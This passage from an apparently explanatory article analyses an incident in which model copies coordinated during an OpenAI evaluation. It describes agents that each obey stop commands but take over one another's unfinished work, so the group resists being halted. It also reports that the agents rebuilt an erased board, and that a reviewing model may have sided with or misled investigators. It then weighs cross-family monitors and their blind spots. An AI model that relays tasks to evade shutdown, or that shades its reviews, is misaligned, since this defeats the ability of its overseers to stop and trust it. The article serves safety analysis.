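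Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, whose result Anderson mentions, go further and show that agents can be individually corrigible, meaning that they accept correction, but incorrigible as a group. For example, two agents might each stop when a person tells them to, but also take over any unfinished work they find. If someone stops the first agent, the second picks up its task. If that person then restarts the first and stops the second, the work moves back. Both agents have obeyed, but the work continues until someone stops both at once. Testing each agent's response to a stop command separately would not reveal the problem.

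Anderson suspects that groups will also drift towards more ambitious goals, since an agent with a large aim has more reason to recruit others, and a group that survives attempts to remove it is likely to be persistent. The agents did rebuild their board after OpenAI erased it, but even at the height of the attack most of them still had the modest aim of passing a test.

Each camp is right about a different kind of failure. Dividing power limits the damage that one mistaken or hijacked controller can do, provided that the parts are really separate. Uniting it gives people a single system to inspect and switch off. Copies of a single model that can message each other, with no one in charge, offer neither advantage, because they can all fail together and people have to find and stop each one separately.

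### Monitors from another model family

Anderson proposes that a monitor should always be a different model from the agents it watches, and ideally come from a different family, which usually means a different developer. The arithmetic supports this even if the outside model is weaker. If two copies of a monitor miss the same 10% of incidents, the pair misses 10%. Replacing one of them with a monitor that misses 20%, independently of the first, brings the pair down to

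0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02,

or 2%.

The investigation provides some evidence that a shared model is a problem. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they worried that its summaries were too charitable. They also couldn't rule out that it had misled them, though they saw no case of this. Better prompts helped somewhat. They had no reviewer from another model family for comparison, so language models in general may have this bias. Shehata and Li did find, though, that families differ in how readily they accept a group's wrong answer.

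The proposal's weak point is its assumption of independence. Developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so models from different families probably share some blind spots, and the pair would then miss more than 2%. The messages that persuaded the agents may also persuade a monitor that reads them. A company would also have to show its confidential research to a competitor's model or run an openly available model that may be less capable. And a monitor from any company will miss a plan spread across several agents if it sees only one transcript at a time.

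For OpenAI in July, having any monitor would have mattered more than which model family it came from. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. A monitor from another family would be a sensible addition, especially for reviewing evidence after an incident, when reviewers should not rely mainly on the suspected model's account. But staff also have to act on alerts. The new rules expect them to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, whereas on 27 June they let the evaluation continue.
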